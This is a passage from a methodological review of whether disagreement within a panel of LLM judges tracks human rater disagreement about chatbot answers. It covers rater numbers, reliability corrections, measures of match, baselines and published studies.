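Careless ratings look like disagreement, and a researcher can't screen them out by removing everyone who disagrees with the majority. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) checked the raters for their ChaosNLI dataset on separate items that had more than 95% agreement. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test for the two main parts of the dataset. Those who stayed were right on about 92% of the check items. On a yes-or-no question, an error rate of 8% would by itself produce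 a variance of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for an even split.

The panel of judges has to stay fixed because a new version of a judge can score quite differently. Registering the plan in advance is one way to prove that nobody adjusted the panel afterwards. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this for models that predict survey answers. It tested models trained on data from 2024 and 2025 against people surveyed in 2026, and identified an analysis that wasn't in the registered plan.

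### How many raters each completion needs

Suppose 70% of the public would call an answer helpful and 30% wouldn't. Four random raters all agree with probability

0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 24.8%

so about a quarter of such answers look uncontroversial. The other possible results are a 3–1 split (48.7%) and a 2–2 split (26.5%). The sample variance, dividing by one less than the number of raters, is therefore 0, 0.25 or 0.33. The true value, 0.21, isn't among them. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, warn about this coarseness in datasets with few raters per item.

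Even five raters can be too few to identify the majority label. The two main parts of ChaosNLI contain items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. With 100 raters, the majority label changed for 25% of the items in one part and 32% in the other. But Nie and colleagues took these unusually close items from two development sets of about 10,000 items each, and the changed labels make up only about 4% and 5% of those sets.

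The table shows how adding raters makes measured variance more reliable on a five-point scale. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured variance that reflects true differences between completions. The figures assume that ratings are roughly normal and that the true variances average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across completions. With n raters, reliability is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.5/(n − 1)). The last column gives the square root of reliability, which is the highest correlation that a noise-free prediction of the true variances could reach with the measured ones.

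| Raters per item | Chance that a 70/30 split looks unanimous | Reliability of the variance | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.8% | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.01% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

More raters per item is not always the best use of money. With a budget of 10,000 ratings, a researcher could have four people rate each of 2,500 completions, or 25 people rate each of 400. If the reliability is known, the researcher can estimate the true correlation to within about 0.08 with the first design and about 0.12 with the second. But with only four raters per completion, the researcher can't tell which completions are contested or how opinions are distributed.

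*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found a similar trade-off in simulations that compared two models with human judgments. More raters per item helped when the metric was the average error or a distance between distributions, while more items helped when the metric counted which model won each item. For average error, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' personal habits, which raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

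Comparing ensemble variance with human disagreement requires at least two human ratings per item, because variance can't be estimated from one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends rating more items once rather than half as many twice, which is standard advice for ranking systems but doesn't apply here.

### Choosing a measure of match

A panel's variance can match the variance of human ratings even when the majority opinions are reversed. If 20% of people approve of an answer and 80% of the panel does, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in both cases. Matching variance would be good enough for deciding which answers to send to a human reviewer, but a model trained on the panel's mean would learn the preference of the minority of people.

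| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of standard deviations | The panel orders completions by divisiveness much as people do | Reversed opinions, wrong amount of spread |
| Variance correlation | The same, with more weight on the most divisive completions | Reversed opinions, wrong amount of spread |
| AUROC for contested items | Contested completions tend to have a higher panel variance | Reversed opinions, number of false alarms |
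| Distance between distributions | The panel's opinions resemble people's | Whether the panel can pick out the contested completions |

A rank correlation is the same for standard deviations and variances because squaring doesn't change their order. Ni and colleagues' variance correlation is a Pearson correlation, so a few completions with very large variances can dominate it. Neither measure detects a panel that is too confident about everything. If 40% and 50% of people say yes to two items and the panel predicts 10% and 20%, it gets the order of the variances right but understates both.

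Computing AUROC requires a definition of "contested", such as human variance above some threshold. AUROC is then the probability that a random contested completion has higher panel variance than a random uncontested one. AUROC doesn't depend on how common contested completions are, so many of the completions a panel flags can be uncontested even if its AUROC is decent. If 10% of completions are contested, and the panel flags 60% of these and 20% of the rest, only a quarter of the flagged completions are contested.

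For yes-or-no labels, the simplest distance between distributions is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of people who say yes. It is 0.6 in the 20/80 example, so it detects the reversal. But it can favour a model that misjudges which item is more contested. In an example from Ni and colleagues, 33% of people say yes to one item and 40% to another. Model A predicts 40% and 33%, and model B predicts 15% and 40%. A has the smaller average gap (0.07 against 0.09), but only B correctly identifies the second item as more contested.

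Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, can be used for more than two labels. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes its use on ChaosNLI. It ignores the order of the labels, which is fine for ChaosNLI's three categories. For ratings, earth mover's distance (also called optimal transport distance) is better because it accounts for order.

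With few raters, even a perfect prediction scores poorly on distance. If the true share is 70% and the model predicts 70%, its average distance from the share observed among four raters is 0.19. With 100 raters it is about 0.04. Researchers should therefore report the average distance for a perfect prediction next to the model's own.

Zhang and Çöltekin propose a measure for answers that split people into opposing camps, for which standard tests are unstable with about five raters. Their Opposition Index is

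2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

If 1 and 2 count as low ratings and 4 and 5 as high, the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4 score 1 on the index, while 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5 score 0.06, even though both sets have a variance of 1. However, the index is sensitive to careless raters, since a single 1 among four 5s scores 0.4.

### Correcting for unreliable labels

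Noise in the human variances lowers their correlation with the panel's variance. To estimate the noise, the researcher splits each item's raters into two random halves, computes the variance in each half, and correlates the halves across items. The Spearman-Brown formula then estimates the reliability of the full sample from the correlation between halves, r:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.25, the reliability is 0.40. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the relation between the observed and true correlations when both measurements are noisy:

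observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the measure of human disagreement has a reliability of 0.40, correcting for noise on the human side alone gives a true correlation of about 0.30 / √0.40 = 0.47. If the panel's variance has a reliability of 0.5, correcting both sides gives 0.67. The 0.47 describes the panel the developer will use, including its noise. The 0.67 estimates what a larger panel of similar judges, or one with more calls, could achieve.

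The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that doubling the number of raters halves the noise, which is true for means. For variances, the noise falls faster when there are few raters. If ratings are normally distributed, it is proportional to 1/(n − 1), so going from two raters to four cuts it to a third. With four raters, the formula therefore understates the reliability, and the corrected correlation is too high. With 25 raters, the error is small.

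The correction also becomes unstable when reliability is low. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares LLM judges with workers' ratings by occupation, the reliability of the human averages was 0.093. This would limit a model's correlation with them to about 0.30. But the interval for the correlation between halves ran from 0.010 to 0.087, which puts the limit between 0.14 and 0.40. An observed correlation of 0.10 could correspond to a true correlation anywhere from 0.25 to 0.71. Researchers should report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations, with intervals.

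Reliability also explains how a model can appear to beat people. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, one model's predictions about ideology correlated at 0.47 with half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other. The correlation between the halves is lower because both contain sampling noise, which the model's predictions don't. Perfect predictions would have correlated at about √0.35 = 0.59 with half of the respondents.

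For the same reason, averages should be compared only with averages of the same size. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between a model and the average human rating of street images. That is almost twice the correlation that two individual raters would have with each other (0.138), but about half the correlation that the average of a second group of the same size would have with the first (0.525). *SCRIBE* (2026), whose items had between 8 and 20 ratings, samples eight per item to keep the number equal. A panel of five judges should likewise be compared with a panel of five people.

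### Baselines and controls

The most basic control is a predictor that ignores the completion. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict how much raters disagree about the toxicity of comments. In detecting whether raters disagreed at all, the models reached an F1 score of about 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But raters disagreed on about 85% of the items, so a model that always predicts disagreement has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1, and its F1 is

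2 × 0.85 × 1 / (0.85 + 1) = 0.92

The high score is therefore not evidence of an ability to distinguish between the items. On the same dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3, which a constant predictor couldn't achieve.

The mean rating is a less obvious problem. Any rating r on a scale from 1 to 5 satisfies (r − 1)(5 − r) ≥ 0. Averaging this over the raters of one completion gives

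variance ≤ (m − 1)(5 − m)

where m is the mean. The variance can reach 4 at a mean of 3, but only 0.76 at a mean of 4.8. If people and judges agree that some answers are excellent, both will have low variances on those answers. This alone can make the variances correlate, even if the panel can't tell which mediocre answers divide people.

A partial correlation removes the part due to a third variable. If a is the correlation between the two variances, and b and c are their correlations with (m − 1)(5 − m), then

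partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

If ensemble variance and human variance correlate at 0.30, and each correlates at 0.5 with the mean rating, their correlation after controlling for the mean is only 0.07. This control is impossible for yes-or-no labels, because the mean p completely determines the variance p(1 − p). Length must also be controlled for, because longer answers could increase both variances for unrelated reasons.

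Other baselines show whether using a panel is worthwhile. They include the variance across repeated calls to one judge, the spread of one judge's score probabilities, and (m − 1)(5 − m), where m is the panel's mean score. If the last one predicts human disagreement as well as the panel's variance does, the judges' disagreement adds nothing beyond their mean score.

Any choice based on human ratings, such as a threshold or judge weights, needs to be checked against other raters. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's raters into two groups, one to estimate the best achievable performance and the other to score the classifier. For the mean control, a researcher can similarly take the mean from one group and the variance from the other, so that one careless rater doesn't affect both.

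Having the same people rate some completions again separates stable differences between people from carelessness. Half the average squared change between a person's two ratings estimates the variance within people. Suppose ten people rate a completion with a variance of 1, and five of them later change their rating by one point. The average squared change is 0.5, so the variance within people is 0.25 and the remaining 0.75 reflects stable differences. High split-half reliability can't replace this check, because if a confusing completion makes everyone guess, both halves of the raters will have a high variance on it. Waiting several days between ratings makes people less likely to repeat their first rating from memory.

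### New prompts and new models

A variance threshold that works on one model's completions may fail on another's, perhaps because the new model writes longer answers or refuses more often. The test set should therefore contain prompts and models that were not used to design the panel.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study a related problem, how to estimate the share of correct answers from an imperfect judge. Their formula can also estimate the share of contested completions. If a panel flags a share f of completions, and human ratings show that it flags a share s of contested completions and correctly leaves a share t of the others unflagged, then

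share contested = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the earlier example, s is 0.6, t is 0.8 and the panel flags 24% of completions. The formula gives 0.04 / 0.4 = 10%, the true share. The formula still works if a new model writes more contested answers, as long as s and t stay the same. Checking that requires new human ratings. Lee and colleagues assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved, so their method needs enough raters per item to settle which completions are contested.

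### Which datasets have enough raters?

The datasets with the most raters per item mostly don't concern AI answers. The agreement figures are the Krippendorff's alphas that Omar and colleagues computed for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Raters per item | Agreement | What people rated | AI answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 | 0.20 | Safety of chatbot conversations | Yes |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.28 | Whether a statement follows from a text | No |
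| Scruples | 30 | 0.38 | Moral judgments about real-life stories | No |
| *Artificial Hivemind* | 25 | – | Completions of open-ended prompts | Yes |
| Civil Comments | Up to about 10 for most | – | Toxicity of comments on news sites | No |
| MultiPref | 4 | 0.28 | Pairs of completions | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | – | Helpfulness of completions | Yes |

ChaosNLI can test whether a method recovers a distribution of opinions. But Nie and colleagues chose the items in its main parts because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so it can't be used to measure how often a panel wrongly signals disagreement on ordinary items. DICES-350 has only 350 conversations and concerns safety, and *Artificial Hivemind* covers only 50 prompts. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have thousands of ordinary completions, but too few raters on each to measure how much people disagree about it.

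Some datasets publish only each item's mean, standard deviation and number of raters. These statistics are enough to estimate the reliability of the means, as *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) does for emotional reactions to images. Estimating the reliability of the variances requires the individual ratings, unless one assumes a shape for their distribution.

### The AltRA-Test

Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test to decide whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. Earlier tests require the same people to label every item, but this one needs only several labels per item and no record of who gave them. It repeats the following procedure many times:

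1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw three human labels, then make a second set in which the LLM's label replaces one of them.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels (H) and for the mixed labels (M).
4. Compute M − H + 0.1 × (1 − H).

The LLM passes if the 5% quantile of the last quantity is above zero. The final term is a margin that lets the replacement increase disagreement by up to 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, LLMs that reasoned before answering passed in 71 of 201 combinations.

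Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement (H) is at least 0.2, because the margin grows as agreement falls. Suppose an LLM guesses at random but uses each label as often as people do. Two of the three pairs in each mixed set then contain a guess, so agreement falls by two thirds of H. At H = 0.2, the loss of 0.13 exceeds the margin of 0.08, so the LLM fails. At H = 0.05, the loss of 0.03 is within the margin of 0.095, so random guessing passes if the sample is large enough. In their simulations, random models started to pass when agreement was below 0.1. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs (text, images, video and speech) had agreement below 0.2.

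Passing the test doesn't validate ensemble variance. In 49 of the 71 passes, the LLM raised agreement, which a judge can do by always giving the most popular answer. A stricter variant also rejects LLMs that raise agreement too much, but it needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, a model exactly as noisy as the human raters passed this variant only 52% of the time. Another variant runs the test separately for each group of raters. Four models passed on DICES-350 as a whole, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters, and with so many groups, some narrow failures could be due to chance.

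All versions use one LLM label per item, so they compare the LLM with people but never compare two judges with each other. Ensemble variance measures only differences between judges. Omar and colleagues leave a test of whole distributions to future work.

### A study that could fail

The following study would test a panel of five judges on ordinary chatbot answers.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
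| Population | Adult chatbot users in one country, with age, gender and education recorded |
| Question | How helpful is this answer to the person who asked, from 1 to 5? |
| Items | 600 completions of different prompts: 200 for setting up, 400 from other models for the test |
| Raters per item | 25, working independently |
| Repeat ratings | The same 25 people rate 100 of the completions again after a week |
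| Judges | Five from different developers, two calls each, fixed in advance |
| Main measure | Partial rank correlation between panel variance and human variance, controlling for length and (m − 1)(5 − m) |
| Other measures | AUROC, earth mover's distance and the Opposition Index |

The validation takes 17,500 human ratings and 6,000 judge calls. The researcher uses the 200 set-up completions to correct for harsh judges and to choose the threshold for "contested". Calling each judge twice lets the researcher subtract call noise from the panel's variance.

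The fairest benchmark for the panel's variance is the variance of five human raters. For each test completion, the researcher sets aside five of the 25 raters at random and checks how well their variance predicts that of the other 20. Under the assumptions in the table of rater numbers, the correlation would be only about 0.43, before any controls. The researcher should test the panel's variance against the same 20 raters, so that the same noise affects both correlations.

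The panel fails if the 95% interval for the main measure lies entirely below 0.20. With 400 completions, the interval extends about 0.10 in each direction, so an estimate below about 0.10 is a failure. The 0.20 cut-off is a matter of judgment. With a reliability of 0.71, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.24, so the panel explains less than 6% of the differences in how much people disagree. The panel also fails if its variance doesn't improve the AUROC over a prediction based on its mean and the answer's length. If the human variances have a reliability below 0.5, the study is inconclusive, and the researcher needs more raters before blaming the judges.

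## Does the variance track human disagreement in the studies so far?

Variance tracks human disagreement only weakly in the studies so far. LLM judges and reward models tend to give more varied scores to items that people disagree about, but in tests on chatbot answers, the correlation between the spread of model scores and the spread of human ratings is mostly below 0.4 and sometimes zero. The evidence is also indirect, because most studies measure the spread of a single judge or reward model, and the main test of an LLM panel uses political texts instead of chatbot answers. In addition, few items have more than five human ratings.

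### One judge's spread on chatbot answers

Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the standard deviation of a judge's score distribution and the standard deviation of human judgments. They used the 961 MT-Bench items on which at least two people had compared the same pair of answers.

| Judge | Scores each answer separately | Scores both together | Picks a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
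| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without reasoning | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

The first column is the most surprising because the judge scored the two answers separately, yet its uncertainty about those scores still helped predict whether people would disagree about which answer was better.

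The same test on 1,000 HelpSteer2 answers used ratings of five attributes. The correlation between GPT-4o's spread and human disagreement was 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and 0.32 for coherence, but 0.02 for complexity and −0.01 for verbosity. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern with lower values. People disagreed about complexity and verbosity roughly as much as about the other attributes, so a lack of disagreement doesn't explain the near-zero correlations. When the judges compared pairs of HelpSteer2 answers, they strongly favoured the answer in one position, and their spread had no correlation with human disagreement.

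These correlations could understate the true relationship because each item has few raters. The totals for MT-Bench imply about 2.6 human judgments for each of the 961 items, and HelpSteer2 has three to five raters per answer. If the reliability were 0.23, as in the earlier illustration for four raters, an observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.50. But the correlations could also overstate the relationship, because they don't control for the mean rating.

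Wang and colleagues also measured the earth mover's distance between the judge's distribution and the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. For helpfulness, GPT-4o's full distribution averaged 0.188, compared with 0.218 for the printed score alone. On MT-Bench, the full distribution brought little improvement. A single score is an easy baseline to beat because it allows for no disagreement among raters. Comparing the judge with a fixed distribution, identical for every answer, would be a harder test.

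### Asking a model how many people would agree

Ni and colleagues told language models to consider possible disagreement, which gave them a better chance of predicting it. They tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on 1,000 random items from each of five sets of yes-or-no labels, keeping only items with more than three human annotations. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and human variance when the model states what share of people would say yes.

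| Task | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot answer (HelpSteer2) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Hate speech | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Positive emotion | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Negative emotion | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The "reasoning models" are the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose developer trained them on problems with checkable answers. The other two columns show results for ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The best set-up for chatbot answers reached only 0.23. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered the averages for chatbot answers to between 0.10 and 0.14.

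Ni and colleagues also sampled ten answers from each model and used their variance, which is closer to how a developer would measure ensemble variance. Having the model state a share gave a higher correlation with human disagreement than sampling did in 95% of 120 comparisons. This is partly because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A perfect model would answer "no" every time whether 10% or 45% of people say yes, so its answers would have no variance. A judge that aims for the consensus verdict has the same problem.

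Written reasoning brought the stated shares closer to the human ones in 72% of comparisons, but it lowered GPT-4o's correlations in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two findings are compatible because reasoning narrows a judge's own score distribution, while a model that has to state a share can use reasoning to identify people who would object.

Ni and colleagues selected 200 items per task on which a third to a half of the annotators were in the minority. On these items, the reasoning models' predicted shares were further from the human shares than the ordinary models' in most comparisons. They also examined a sample of 40 items on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave diverging predictions. They found that R1's reasoning usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

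None of the models did well on these items. The true shares all lie between 33% and 67%, so always answering 50% would give an average error of at most 0.167. The average errors in the three groups of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.29. Always answering 50% has an unfair advantage because it relies on every item being contested, but a model that identified these items as contested should have had a similar error.

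### Thirteen models and three coders

The clearest evidence that a panel's disagreement rises with human disagreement comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026) took one yes-or-no coding task, such as whether a text concerns gun control, from each of 14 published studies. They drew 100 texts per study and coded them all themselves, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language models then coded the same texts using the same instructions.

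They measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that say yes. This is twice the variance, and an even split scores 0.5. The table separates studies by how well the three coders agreed overall.

| Studies | Coders unanimous | Coders split | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha above 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
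| Krippendorff's alpha below 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.09 to 0.22 |

The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that split the coders, but their disagreement on these texts was still modest, with an average score of 0.250. One dissenter among 13 models gives a score of 0.14 and two give 0.26, so the average is close to what two dissenters per text would produce. The same average would also arise if the models were unanimous on half the texts and evenly split on the other half.

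With only three coders, the true gap may be larger, because all three will agree 37% of the time on a text that splits the public 70 to 30. But some of the gap may come from easy texts. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Most texts in those studies are obviously unrelated to the topic, so people and models agree on them, and a simple keyword search might also separate them from the contested ones.

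Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers to code 20 texts per study. The workers' Gini impurity was 0.14 higher on texts that the models disagreed about than on texts they agreed about, and 0.10 higher on texts that had split the three coders than on the others. For each study, the researchers chose the ten texts with the most model agreement and the ten with the least, but didn't select for extremes of human agreement. The larger difference for models therefore doesn't show that models predict the crowd better than coders do.

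Some of the shared disagreement came from vague instructions. When researchers in one study wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the coders' agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed better with the coders. A panel's variance may therefore come from a badly worded rubric rather than a conflict between people's values.

### Higher on average, unreliable for one answer

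The variance can be a poor predictor of whether a particular answer is contested, even when its average is much higher for contested answers than for the rest. Suppose a panel scores 1,000 answers, 200 of them contested. The standard deviation of the panel's scores averages 1.0 points on contested answers and 0.8 on the rest. Within each group, the panel's standard deviations are roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

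The difference between the averages is 0.2, with a standard error of

0.4 × √(1/200 + 1/800) = 0.032

At more than six standard errors, the difference is almost certainly real. Now suppose the developer flags every answer on which the panel's standard deviation is above 1.1:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contested | 80 | 120 |
| Not contested | 181 | 619 |

Only 31% of the flagged answers are contested, compared with 20% of all answers, and the panel misses 60% of the contested ones. The AUROC is 0.64, and the panel's spread correlates at 0.20 with whether an answer is contested. Averaging over hundreds of answers cancels most of the variation within each group, but a decision about one answer is subject to all of that variation.

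A developer could still use such a panel to compare groups of answers, but only very large ones. If 10% of the answers on one topic are contested and 30% on another, the panel's average spread differs by only 0.04 points. The developer would need about 800 answers on each topic for that difference to be twice its standard error.

### Models trained on human disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training their reward models on human labels produces a better signal, using 500 held-out pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The models had to identify pairs where some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. The table gives the AUROC.

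| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar models | 0.400 to 0.494 | 0.481 to 0.489 |
| Gaussian, trained on wins and losses | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Gaussian, trained on graded preferences | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-level classifier | – | 0.648 |

The scalar models include two much larger public ones, with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, so size alone didn't help. The distributional models all did better than chance. For the Gaussian models, the score behind the AUROC isn't the variance alone. Zhang and colleagues used

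|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where a low value signals a contested pair, and chose λ on separate human-labelled data. A developer without such labels would have to guess it.

The results are also imprecise. Contested pairs make up about 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. If the test sets have the same proportions, they contain only about 55 and 75 contested pairs, so their AUROCs are uncertain by roughly 0.08 and 0.07, respectively. The classifier's lead over the graded Gaussian model on HelpSteer2 could therefore be due to chance.

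AUROCs can be compared with correlations if we assume the scores are roughly normal. With 15% of pairs contested, an AUROC of 0.648 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19, and 0.582 to about 0.10. For MultiPref, 0.615 corresponds to about 0.13. The comparison is rough because correlations with a yes-or-no category tend to be lower than with a continuous measure. Still, these specially trained models don't look clearly better than the language models without special training that Ni and colleagues asked to predict disagreement on HelpSteer2.

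Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models on human labels to predict the share of people who would say yes. The better one, DeBERTa-V3, reached a variance correlation of 0.55 for hate speech and 0.53 for negative emotion, compared with at most 0.46 and 0.44 for the large models. But it reached only 0.02 on HelpSteer2. Disagreement about chatbot answers may be harder to learn because it depends on the prompt, a long answer and the reader's purpose, while a single insulting word can divide readers of a short post.

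The HelpSteer2 result also shows why a study should report more than one measure. On the contested subset, the other small model, ModernBERT, had an average error of 0.094, far below any large model's, but its variance correlation on the random HelpSteer2 items was 0.003. It probably predicted shares near 50% for almost every item, which is accurate on contested items but doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

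Zhang and Çöltekin trained small models on much larger sets of graded ratings and got similar correlations. They held out a quarter of each dataset for testing.

| Dataset | Items | Raters per item | Rank correlation of variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 35,800 | About 4 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Hate speech | 5,990 | About 11 | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Toxicity | 106,000 | About 5 | 0.29 to 0.31 |

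The ranges cover six training methods. The correlations depended more on the dataset than on the method, and the highest came from the smallest dataset, which has the most raters per item. This may be because more raters measure the human variance better, although the datasets also differ in their texts and scales.

The predicted variances clustered in the middle. The models predicted higher variance for items with more disagreement, but hardly separated moderate from high variance. For items with an Opposition Index near 1, where raters split evenly between the two ends of the scale, the models predicted only about 0.4.

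Some of this clustering is unavoidable. When it is hard to tell from the text how much people will disagree, predictions close to the average minimise the expected squared error. If such predictions have correlation r with the measured variance, an item's prediction will on average be r² times as far from the mean as its measured variance is. With r = 0.45, an item two standard deviations above the mean gets an average prediction 0.4 standard deviations above it. Careless raters also inflate some of the extreme measured values. Zhang and Çöltekin add that some disagreement depends on the raters' experiences and beliefs, which no model can infer from the text.

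A fixed cut-off, such as sending every answer with a variance above 1 to a human, will therefore miss many of the most divisive answers. Sending the top few per cent of answers by predicted variance to a human instead avoids the problem of scale, but not the errors in the ranking.

### Do predicted peaks match divided opinions?

The diffusion reward model draws many sample rewards for each answer, so in principle it can show whether opinions form separate groups. Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied judgment distributions) compared its output with repeated human ratings. The samples had several peaks for 63.2% of answers with polarised ratings, and for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point.

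The number of predicted peaks therefore gives some information about polarisation. As a yes-or-no flag for polarised answers, it has an AUROC of 0.63, about the same as the best of Zhang and colleagues' models. But if 10% of answers were polarised and the rest were like the low-disagreement group, only 16% of the answers with several predicted peaks would be polarised.

The model predicted the shapes of the distributions less well. For ratings of correctness, it did worse on two of three distance measures than a constant prior, which gives every answer the same distribution and so contains no information about which answers divide people. A model can rank answers by how much they divide people and still do worse than this prior if its distributions have peaks that are too sharp or in the wrong places. The sampling procedure may contribute to these errors because it exaggerates whatever distinguishes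 one answer from others.

The version that predicts attribute scores was trained on examples from several public datasets. If those examples include the rated answers, or other answers to the same prompts, the results are too favourable. A clean test would remove both from the training data.

### A parallel from image recognition

Image datasets can have far more raters per item. In CIFAR-10H, 51 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs, and in FER+, up to ten people labelled the emotion on each face. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) used both datasets to compare models' uncertainty with human disagreement. They trained eight image classifiers from three model families on one label per image.

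Each model's own uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.55 with human disagreement. Disagreement among the eight models tracked human disagreement only modestly better. The models were unanimous on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H photographs, while the people were unanimous on 35.7%.

The difference in the number of voters could produce that gap even if the models are not overconfident. If every person and every model had an independent 2% chance of departing from the usual label, 51 people would be unanimous 0.98⁵¹ ≈ 36% of the time and eight models 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time, which is close to both figures.

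The comparison is fairer on FER+, where the numbers of people and models are similar. The table counts the 3,572 test images.

| | Models unanimous | Models divided |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 815 | 186 |
| People divided | 1,195 | 1,376 |

People were divided in 88% of the cases where the models were divided, and in 59% of the cases where the models were unanimous. Disagreement between models was therefore a useful warning that people would disagree, but its absence was weak evidence that they would agree. Singh and Pakrashi trained the FER+ models on majority labels, which leave out the minority's answers, so a model trained on the full set of votes might do better.

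### Would newer judges do better?

Most of the results for chatbot answers come from models well behind those available in October 2026. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o from August 2024 and Llama-3.1-8B as judges. Ni and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 and other models of that generation, and Zhang and colleagues built their reward models on Llama-3-8B. Nakamura and colleagues' panel is the most recent. Five of its 13 models were released in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

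Better models don't necessarily track disagreement better. Across the sizes Ni and colleagues tested, larger models tended to predict both human variance and the majority label more accurately, but the trend was more consistent for the majority label. For negative emotion, larger models were worse at predicting the variance. The reasoning models did poorly on contested items, and many newer judges may have the same weakness because they have had similar training.

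Nakamura and colleagues' panel includes strong models, but it doesn't settle the matter because it also includes several with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The oldest, Mistral 7B, agreed with the coders much less than the others did. Weak models make more mistakes on difficult texts, which are often the texts that divide people, so their errors may explain some of the panel's extra disagreement there. The researchers recommend excluding models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other. This would remove some errors from the variance, but the remaining models might rarely disagree.

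## Why do judges agree with one another where people do not?

LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes on the same items, so a panel contains far fewer independent opinions than it has members. An error that every judge shares adds nothing to the ensemble variance, and a panel can therefore be unanimous about an item that divides people. Several studies from 2026 measure how much independence panels lose, but they don't establish the cause.

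### How correlated errors shrink a panel

Suppose the errors of k judges average zero, each with variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's mean:

variance of the mean = (kv + k(k − 1)ρv) / k² = v(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

With n independent judges, this variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

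effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, and to one judge if their errors are identical. As k grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.25, even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only four independent judges.

The rest of the error shows up as disagreement within the panel. The expected ensemble variance is v(1 − 1/k)(1 − ρ), and this plus the variance of the mean equals v. A higher correlation therefore shifts error from the ensemble variance, which a developer can see, to the mean, where a developer can't detect it without human ratings, no matter how many judges are added.

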